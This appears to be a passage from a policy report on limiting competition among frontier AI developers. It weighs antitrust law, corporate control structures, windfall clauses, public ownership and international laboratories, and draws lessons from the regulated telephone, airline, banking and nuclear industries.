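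Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares the plan to what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. The article argues that Anthropic plays both roles in AI, because it binds itself to accept embedded evaluators and then asks the state to impose the same burden on its rivals.

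The main reply is that a sincere company would ask for the same thing. Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, one of its executives told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A firm in that position may want a limit on everyone because that is the only kind it can obey without falling behind, as Bueno de Mesquita also argued. We therefore can't tell from the request whether a company wants safety or protection, and it may well want both.

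The terms of a rule are more informative, because different terms help different companies. Audits and licences can keep newcomers out. A speed limit that applies only to the most capable models is less likely to do this, since companies behind the leaders can use the time to catch up. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Amodei, puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders stood still for six weeks and Meta did not, the gap would shrink to about two and a half months. The speed limit is therefore less open than audits to the charge of regulatory capture, but more open to the charge of forming a cartel, because all the leading firms could save money while customers wait.

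A legislature can make the rules less useful to incumbents, for example by exempting small developers or having a public body choose and pay the evaluators. The second measure matters because companies can otherwise hire their own evaluators. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen applies even more directly to an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates.

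### A law compared with a private pact

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest answer to the antitrust problem, but also the least likely to come soon. A law could also bind a company that refuses to sign anything, and a public agency could punish violations. Amodei, who had suggested coordination between companies in September, put more weight on legislation in November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wants Congress, among other things, to require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it.

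Since a 1961 decision about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly petition the government, even for a law that restricts competition. So Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may lobby Congress together to limit the pace of AI development, though agreeing on such a limit among themselves would be legally risky.

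Legislation also has drawbacks. Sacks warned that a regulator would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), and that China would not adopt the same limits. A private pact could start sooner, and its members could revise it within weeks if a test proved useless. It could also include foreign companies that Congress can't regulate, although they would be free to leave. Felstead's preferred compromise, which stops short of a statute ordering pauses, is a narrow legal mechanism for safety cooperation, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

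The prospects for a federal law improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress after an election in which AI was a major issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but calls the timing uncertain because a Republican remains president. A leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which partly addresses Sacks's complaint about small companies. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

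The bill covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors. None of these requirements would limit how fast anyone develops AI. A statute protects companies from antitrust claims only when they do what it orders, so passing the bill without a speed limit would not make an agreement among developers to slow down any more lawful.

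## Proposals to change who owns and builds advanced AI

Some proposals would change what investors can demand of AI companies, divide the profits differently, or put someone else in charge of building the most advanced systems. Limits on the pace of development, by contrast, would leave the same companies competing under the same owners.

### OpenAI's limits on its investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but by 2019 it had decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. Directors with a financial stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it would merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a race,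 even if its investors got nothing.

A cap on returns can make investors more cautious, but only when returns could exceed the cap. Suppose the cap is 100 times their investment. A careful plan is certain to return that much, while a reckless one has an even chance of returning 1,000 times their investment or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan has an expected return of 500 times, so investors prefer it. With the cap, its expected return falls to 50 times, so they prefer the careful plan. But if the careful plan returned 10 times their investment and the reckless one had an even chance of returning 50 times or nothing, they would prefer the reckless plan with or without the cap. The cap might therefore have restrained investors when AGI was near, but it would not have discouraged them from rushing to sell a chatbot.

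Nonprofit control of OpenAI was supposed to deal with everyday pressure. It proved weak in November 2023, when pressure from staff and investors reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him then resigned, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

Investors later gained more direct leverage. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, from Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, relays reports that investors in two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain dates. Altman gave a different reason for ending the profit cap, saying in May 2025 that it had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." Obsolete objected that the cap would matter only if OpenAI did extremely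 well. If competition made that unlikely, investors would have had little reason to fight the cap.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. Returns are no longer capped. Obsolete had used an economist's estimates to imagine AGI making OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have kept less than 1 percent of that under the old caps, but a 27 percent stake would be worth over $8 trillion, before any dilution from new shares.

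The public lost much of its claim to the profits but gained some safeguards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change in court, set conditions for allowing it. Under the terms agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation can also replace the company's directors, though at first the two boards had almost the same members. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

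The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. It is not yet clear whether the committee would stop a model that management wanted to release.

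### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders designed a different protection, a Long-Term Benefit Trust run by five trustees with no financial interest in the company's performance. The trust holds a single special share that elects directors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes the board of seven that Anthropic set out before its stock-market listing. The trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders elect three more, with the founders casting 50.1 percent of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to approve the choice. So although the trust elects or nominates four of the seven directors, it can count on only three seats in a dispute with the founders.

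The trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Public investors have even less influence, and the shares designed for business partners carry almost no votes. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders and their special share are gone, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board in one election.

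These arrangements make it hard for impatient shareholders to remove careful managers. They don't stop customers from moving to a faster rival, or investors from refusing to provide more money. They also give seven people a great deal of power over a technology they consider dangerous. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This promise is reassuring if the founders judge the risks well, but the same protections would make it harder to correct them if they don't.

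### Sharing the prize

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause to spread the wealth from AI. Developers would promise in advance to give a large part of any extraordinary profits to good causes, which would change what they are competing for.

The clause could also make development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* added it to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms cut safety partly because of enmity, or how much they mind a rival's success. If the winner must give half the prize to causes that the losers also value, losing is less bad, so firms have less reason to take risks to win.

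The paper measures how much firms dislike the donations on the same scale as enmity. At 0, giving the money away is as good as keeping it, and at 1 it is no better than a disaster. If every firm pledges a share *τ* of the prize, and dislikes the donations by an amount *d*, the clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − *τ*) ÷ (1 − *τd*)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety without a clause is 50 percent. The paper's formulas give these results for different pledges:

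| Share pledged | Dislike of donations | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 56% | 0.2 | 100% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 83% | 0.8 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Both firms gain from the second and third arrangements, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than the money they give away. The leader would reject the last arrangement. It would also reject any clause if its lead were already large enough to let it take every precaution.

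The clause can't influence a firm that cares only about its own profits. Money given away is worth nothing to such a firm, so *d* is 1, the fraction above equals 1, and enmity stays the same whatever the firm pledges. Sharing the prize with the losing developers might influence such a firm, but competitors who agreed to share their profits would face obvious antitrust problems.

The clause also needs every serious competitor to join. The paper suggests a contract that takes effect only once they have all signed, so no firm has to go first. Firms must also believe that the winner will pay, even though a company that wealthy might be able to obstruct the courts. The paper finds that firms stand to gain more by signing when the race is more dangerous. It also finds that they would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead, though the leader might want to weaken it.

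No group of developers has adopted such a clause. OpenAI had a similar cap, but it applied only to OpenAI and no longer exists. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth. If every developer gave up 5 percent of the prize, and *d* were 0.2, the leader's safety in the example would rise only from 50 to 52 percent.

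### Public stakes and nationalization

A legislature could require AI companies to share ownership with the public. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, Senator Sanders's plan would put half the stock of the largest AI companies in a public fund, and the government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners. A fund that owned half of every leading American developer would earn about the same whichever one won, so it would have no financial reason to help one overtake another.

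However, the fund would still gain if the whole industry grew faster. The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how tempting such gains could be. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that the stake of about 10 percent, acquired for $10 billion in August 2025, rose in value to $50 billion in less than a year. President Trump said he "should have asked for more". Officials who expect similar gains from AI companies may be reluctant to slow them down.

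OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that limited public stakes could make AI companies more acceptable to the public. Beyond that, a small stake without votes would do little for safety, because the public would get some of the profits but no say over the pace of development.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) rejects Sanders's plan as unfair. Sanders says that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, and Reason replies that "influence does not create ownership." This argues against taking the shares as repayment for that knowledge. It is less relevant to a government that wants voting power in the companies because their products could endanger people who never bought them.

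Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Congress would have to pass a law to nationalize the companies, and the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. At its closing price on 30 November, Anthropic alone would cost about $1.4 trillion. Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI "were a government project", although Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes him as saying he thought this unlikely. In June 2026 he argued that neither a handful of companies nor a handful of governments should control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

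Nationalization would end the competition among American companies but not the rivalry with China. A government might even merge the companies to develop AI faster, as the congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI seemed to intend.

A government that owned the only laboratory would also face less resistance. A private developer can refuse a military contract it considers dangerous, but the staff of a national laboratory would have to obey orders or leave. The government could classify the laboratory's failures, too. Much of what the public knows about AI accidents in 2026 came from company disclosures, outside evaluators and employees who spoke out, and an employee who revealed the same things about a classified program could go to prison. Parliamentary committees and inspectors with security clearance could provide some scrutiny, but voters would have to trust them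 without seeing the evidence.

### An international laboratory

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" take their name from the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mainly European countries jointly fund. Some supporters want a public research center that works alongside companies, while others want an international laboratory that replaces companies in developing the most advanced AI.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made the more radical proposal in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, which other writers call the Multilateral AGI Consortium, would develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would forbid such work everywhere else but let companies continue to build narrower systems. The proposal resembles the 1946 American plan for international ownership of dangerous atomic facilities.

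The prohibition would end the race. Without it, the new laboratory would be one more competitor, though a cautious public project might encourage private developers to take more care, as the Chicago model suggests. To enforce the prohibition, governments would need to detect secret training runs, as they would under any treaty to halt development. The United States and China would also have to share control of a technology that each fears the other will use against it. Hausenloy and his co-authors deliberately left aside whether a ban was politically feasible.

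The two versions also conflict over openness. CERN publishes its results, which helps outsiders find mistakes. An exclusive AI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous methods secret, because anyone who obtained them could restart the race.

The nearest attempt at such a consortium is much more modest. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan for "AI gigafactories", large computing centers with public and private funding, and likened it to a CERN for AI. The centers are meant to help more European companies and scientists train large models, so they would add competitors rather than remove them as the consortium would.

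### A public developer beside private ones

Governments can also support a public developer and leave private companies free to compete with it, as Switzerland did with Apertus. Kalash reports that India instead provides public money and computing power to domestic developers and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI.

A public developer would give regulators a source of knowledge independent of the companies. If every company says that a full safety test takes four months, but a public laboratory with similar models can do one in six weeks, the regulator has a good reason to doubt the companies. This works only if the laboratory stays close enough to the frontier to understand the newest models. But if its funding depends on matching every private release, it will face the same pressure to hurry as the companies it is supposed to check.

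### Separating the layers of the industry

Critics of monopoly worry more about companies that control several parts of the AI industry than about the number of model developers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Google operates in all four. A cloud company that also trains models could give its own researchers the best chips and make a rival wait.

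Narechania and Sitaraman favor several older tools of economic regulation. Structural separation would forbid a company in one layer from owning a business in another. Utility-style duties would require a cloud company, for example, to serve all customers on equal terms. The government could also offer a public option, such as publicly owned computing power, so researchers and small companies would not depend on a few private suppliers.

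Congress would probably have to legislate to separate the whole industry, because antitrust courts usually deal with one company's conduct at a time. Reason mentions Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2019 plan to treat the largest technology companies as "platform utilities" and separate them from businesses that used their platforms. Congress never enacted the plan. In 2025 a federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he restricted exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its AI assistant, Gemini. Another judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp.

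Reason argues that such interventions are unnecessary because dominance fades on its own, as Facebook's did when teenagers lost interest. The argument is more convincing for AI models, where the lead can change within months, than for chips, where factories and expertise take years to build. It also does little to reassure people worried about safety, because frequent changes of leader are a sign of the close race they fear.

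### Fewer developers or less private power

These proposals have conflicting aims. Having fewer developers would usually be safer if the main danger is competitive pressure, but if it is private power, it makes sense to have more developers or to give the public more control over a few. The table shows how each proposal would affect both dangers.

| Proposal | Number of frontier developers | Who gains power |
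|---|---|---|
| Founder or nonprofit control | Unchanged | Founders, or the nonprofit's directors |
| Windfall clause | Unchanged | Whoever decides how to spend the donations |
| Public stake with votes | Unchanged at first | The government |
| Nationalization | One per country, if governments take over every developer | The government |
| Exclusive international laboratory | One | Its member states |
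| Public developer beside private ones | One more | A public agency |
| Separation of layers | Unchanged or higher | Application makers and smaller developers |

Separating the layers could reconcile the two concerns, because the dangerous race is mostly among companies that train the most capable models. A law could limit how many companies do this, forbid them from owning cloud services or applications, and require them to sell to everyone on equal terms. That would leave few companies in the race but many independent ones in the other layers. A cloud company without its own model could also help enforce limits on training, since it would have no reason to favor any developer, though it would still want to sell as much computing power as possible.

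Separation without such limits might make developers less careful. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year from models and spend $9 billion on them, and one also makes a $50 billion profit from advertising. If a six-month delay halves their income from models, the advertising company's profit falls from $51 billion to $46 billion, while the other company goes from a $1 billion profit to a $4 billion loss. Separating the first company's models from its advertising would leave two developers that would lose money if they waited. Equal access might add to the pressure by making it easier for customers to switch to the newest model.

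Public ownership can satisfy both sides only if it reduces the number of builders without reducing the number of people who can stop them. Suppose a single public laboratory needs the consent of four independent bodies before it uses a new system, and each body has a 70 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous use. The chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent. However, if each body wrongly blocks 10 percent of harmless uses, the four together will block about a third of them. And if one president appoints the members of all four, they may make the same mistakes, and the chance that they all miss a dangerous use could be close to 30 percent.

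An international laboratory would have an advantage here, because no single government would appoint all its overseers. American and Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to share political reasons for ignoring a danger. Suspicion between the two countries would make the laboratory safer once it existed, but it is also the main reason their governments might never agree to build it.

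## Industries where competition was limited for the sake of safety or reliability

For much of the twentieth century, American law limited competition in telephones, airlines, banking and nuclear technology. Supporters argued that the limits would make each industry safer or more reliable. Most of the limits lasted for decades, so governments can clearly suspend competition, though it is harder to establish whether doing so made anyone safer.

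### One telephone company

Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies began to compete with the Bell System, which American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) came to control. By 1907 the independents had about half the country's telephones. Prices fell, but rival networks in the same town often did not connect, so a shop that wanted to take calls from all its customers had to pay for two telephones.

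AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, argued that one company should run a single telephone system and accept regulation in return. In December 1913, facing an antitrust suit, AT&T promised the Attorney General that it would give up control of the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and stop buying competitors without regulators' approval. This promise, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, protected the remaining independents but did not restore competition within towns. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if regulators approved them, and in 1934 it put interstate service under the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). AT&T had become a regulated monopoly, a firm that the law shields from competitors in return for duties on price and service.

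The share of American households with a telephone rose from about 35 percent in 1920 to about 90 percent in 1970. Incomes also rose a great deal in those years, so AT&T's monopoly doesn't explain all of the increase. One drawback of the monopoly was AT&T's control over what customers attached to the network. Its tariff, the list of terms it filed with regulators, banned any device the company had not supplied.

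The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a call. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, but the cup's maker appealed. In *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956), the D.C. Circuit judges noted that a customer could muffle a call in much the same way by cupping a hand. They held that people could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental."

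AT&T rewrote its tariff in 1957 and used the new version against the Carterfone, a device that let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on a telephone. An operator placed the telephone handset in the device's cradle, and it passed sound between the telephone and the radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, made about 4,500 between 1959 and 1966. AT&T argued that a company responsible for the whole telephone system needed absolute control over every part. It said that otherwise responsibility for faults would be divided, and makers of outside equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

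The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. The commissioners found no adequate evidence that AT&T had to ban harmless devices to do its job, and noted that a space probe doesn't need a single supplier for all its parts. AT&T could set technical standards, exclude equipment that did damage, and revise the standards whenever it improved the network. But it could not ban "harmless as well as harmful devices", especially while it approved its own connecting equipment. The official who heard the evidence had wanted to keep a general ban because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network", but the commissioners replied that nobody had shown this risk to be substantial.

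The danger was partly real. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that uncontrolled connections could injure telephone workers and disrupt other people's calls, though it thought certified equipment could prevent this. The website History of Computer Communications describes a 1974 dispute over an answering machine that the FCC assumed could not hurt the network because it ran on only four batteries. The machine had a design fault and could cause harm in some circumstances.

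AT&T also gave up its control slowly. Its next tariff still barred customers from supplying their own equipment for sending dialing signals. Objectors told the FCC that AT&T was again assuming harm in advance, but the commissioners let the tariff take effect. In the second half of the 1970s, the FCC finally began registering equipment from any maker if it met published technical standards. AT&T's monopoly of the network itself ended when the company was broken up in 1984. The Defense Department had urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case, arguing that national security depended on a single network.

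### Airlines and their profits

In 1938 Congress gave a new federal agency, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board, control over which airlines could fly, on which routes and at what fares. Several airlines were in financial trouble, and crashes, including one in 1935 that killed a US senator, had alarmed the public. Supporters of the law argued that cut-throat competition would ruin airlines and tempt them to skimp on safety.

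Over the next 40 years, the Board admitted no new airlines to the main group of national carriers, and passengers paid higher fares as a result. The Board did not control airlines that flew only within California or Texas, and in the 1970s they charged about half as much as regulated airlines did for flights of similar length.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out control of fares and entry but left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and inspects airlines, in charge of safety. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, average annual fatal accidents fell from 6.3 under regulation to 3.8 afterwards, and passenger deaths fell from 168.2 to 121.9. But jet engines and better air traffic control had been making flying safer for decades, so this comparison may overstate the effect of deregulation. In *Financial Influences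 on Airline Safety* (1987), the economist Nancy Rose compared accident rates with their earlier trend. She found no decline in safety after deregulation and weak evidence of an improvement.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined the supporters' argument more directly by asking whether airlines had more accidents after less profitable years. She studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, measuring profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4 percent lower. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

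This main estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. That counts against the explanation that good managers produce both profits and safety. The effect also seemed two or three times as large for the smaller airlines in her sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. But the accident figures were too imprecise to prove that the effect differed by airline size.

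Rose's figures also suggest how profits could matter for safety even though deregulation did no visible harm. If competition cut an airline's margin by five percentage points, her main estimate implies about 5 percent more accidents at a typical airline, and her highest estimate for smaller airlines implies about 15 percent more. But other improvements were reducing the accident rate by about 7 percent a year, which would offset the increase in under a year at the typical airline and in about two years at the smaller one.

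Limiting competition doesn't guarantee profits either. Rose recalled economists' argument that airlines that could not compete on price had competed on service instead, such as better meals and more frequent flights, and that this used up much of the money from high fares. Later research has also questioned the link between profits and safety. Brigham Young University reports that its researcher Peter Madsen found earlier results contradictory and argued that safety does not simply rise or fall with profits.

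Rose thought her results could help the FAA decide where to send its inspectors, but she did not treat them as a case for or against deregulation. A regulator that watched struggling airlines more closely could reduce the danger she found without raising fares for every passenger.

### Banks with something to lose

After thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s, the Banking Act of 1933 insured deposits, banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the interest on savings. Many legislators believed that banks had made risky loans to cover the cost of outbidding one another for deposits. A 1935 law made it harder to open a new bank, and many states restricted branches.

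Fewer than ten insured banks failed in most years between the mid-1940s and the mid-1970s, compared with more than 200 in 1988. Deposit insurance and a growing economy also help explain the low number of failures in those decades, and savers bore part of the cost of capping interest rates. In 1979 an ordinary savings account at a bank paid at most 5.25 percent while prices rose by about 13 percent, so savings lost about 7 percent of their purchasing power that year. Many savers moved their money to money-market funds, which offered similar accounts without the cap. Congress voted in 1980 to phase out most of the caps.

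Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that the deposit insurance system ran into trouble after working for most of 50 years because competition had reduced banks' charter values. A bank's charter value is the value of the future profits it can expect because the law limits its competitors. If the bank fails, its owners lose those profits as well as the money they put in.

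Suppose a bank's owners have invested $10 million. They consider a gamble with an even chance of making them $30 million or bankrupting the bank, in which case deposit insurance repays the customers. If the charter has no value, the owners gain $10 million on average, so they take the gamble. If the charter is worth $40 million, failure costs them $50 million, and they lose $10 million on average. They would refuse the gamble whenever the charter was worth more than $20 million.

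In a working paper with the same title, Keeley (1988) tested the idea using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid less to borrow from uninsured lenders, who evidently considered them safer. *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) reports that the average charter value in Keeley's data fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s.

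Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, replied that the overall evidence was "mixed" and that banks can become riskier when they have fewer competitors. Keeley's argument covers only the bank's choices, but borrowers make choices too. A bank with few rivals can charge borrowers higher interest, and borrowers who owe more may take bigger risks.

A bank with too little competition can end up with riskier loans, because it can charge higher interest rates, which can lead borrowers to take more risk. For example, a business borrows $100 and can choose a safe project that returns $115 or a risky one that returns either $120 or nothing, with equal chances. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the owner with $10, while the risky one is worth $7.50 on average, because the owner can default if it fails. At 12 percent, the safe project leaves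 $3 and the risky one is worth $4, so the owner takes the risk.

The follow-up *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) tested a similar model on about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialized countries. In both groups, more competition was associated with a lower risk of failure.

The result can also depend on which limit a government removes. Furlong and Kwan describe research by Jayaratne and Strahan, who found that banks' loan losses and operating costs fell after states allowed them to open branches statewide, and attributed this to efficient banks taking business from inefficient ones. A bank confined to one town also depends heavily on that town's economy. So a cap on interest rates might make banks safer while a limit on branches makes them more fragile, even though both limit competition.

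### International ownership of atomic energy

The most ambitious of these plans never took effect. In March 1946 an American government committee proposed that an international authority should own or control uranium supplies and run the world's most dangerous atomic plants. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, led its expert advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

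The Acheson–Lilienthal plan proposed that an international authority own all enrichment plants, because inspection alone was a weak safeguard. If countries could run their own plants to make fuel, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was also making bomb material. If only the authority could lawfully own a plant, anyone else who built one would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alert the others without gaining a decisive advantage.

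Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, and refused to give up its veto. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The proposal passed a UN commission vote at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

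The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about which of them should take a risk first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, and the United States would have had to disarm before it could be sure the inspections worked. Stalin's government was already building a bomb, so gentler terms might not have saved the plan. An international AI laboratory would face much the same difficulty today if one country joined with a large lead.

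### A government monopoly, and its end

The US Congress created a domestic atomic monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and almost all the plants that could make it, although private contractors ran many of the plants. Congress did this mainly for military control and secrecy, not to prevent accidents.

The government monopoly kept private companies from competing to own nuclear technology, but it did not stop the arms race with the Soviet Union. The American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than a thousand in 1953. Secrecy also shielded bad decisions from public scrutiny. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, partly to test ways of detecting Soviet plants from a distance. The public did not learn of this until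 1986.

Fear that other countries would lead in nuclear power helped to end the government monopoly. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and own reactors under license. Electricity companies still hesitated because insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident. Congress then had to help create a market it had once abolished, and in 1957 the Price–Anderson Act limited the companies' liability and promised up to $500 million of government money for victims. Until the mid-1970s, a single agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

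### Operators that inspected one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation, but it threatened every company that owned a reactor, because another accident could have led the government to close all the reactors. That year, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experts from other companies' plants, inspect each plant and give it a confidential rating. Chief executives hear the ratings in front of their peers, and a company with a poor rating pays more for insurance.

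In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, also found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island. They used these outages as an indicator of safety because most begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts extreme stress on the equipment. But the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tightened its rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

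INPO also depended on the regulator's power. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owners a scathing assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Even the two bodies together could miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had recently allowed the owner to postpone an inspection by several weeks.

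When U.S. nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), they mostly sold electricity in separate territories at prices that state officials set. A company could therefore tell another how to train its operators without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to keep what they learn to themselves.

### Reactors in a competitive market

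Starting in the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, and the NRC commissioned Bier, Joosten and colleagues to study how economic deregulation might affect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the plants that moved into the market with changes at those that stayed regulated, to separate the effect of the move from improvements that all plants shared. She reported fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less exposure of workers to radiation at the plants that moved. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The plants that moved were also producing much more electricity.

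Her explanation is that shutdowns became more expensive for owners. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour. A company that sells its power in a market loses $720,000 each day the reactor is closed, while a utility with regulated prices might recover much of its costs from customers. A market can therefore reward careful maintenance, as long as a regulator has the power to close an unsafe plant.

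The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered mistakes in the data and method. They found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. They disagree about whether safety improved or stayed about the same, but neither result supports the fear that markets made the plants more dangerous.

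However, none of these figures measures the chance of a meltdown, as Hausman acknowledged. A company could get better at avoiding small, costly interruptions while neglecting a rare disaster for which it would pay only part of the damage. She also warned that the owner of a plant near closure might skip repairs, because the plant has few future profits left to protect. The banks Keeley studied took more risks for the same reason.

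### What made the limits possible

The table compares the conditions that helped governments limit competition with those in AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Past industries | AI in 2026 |
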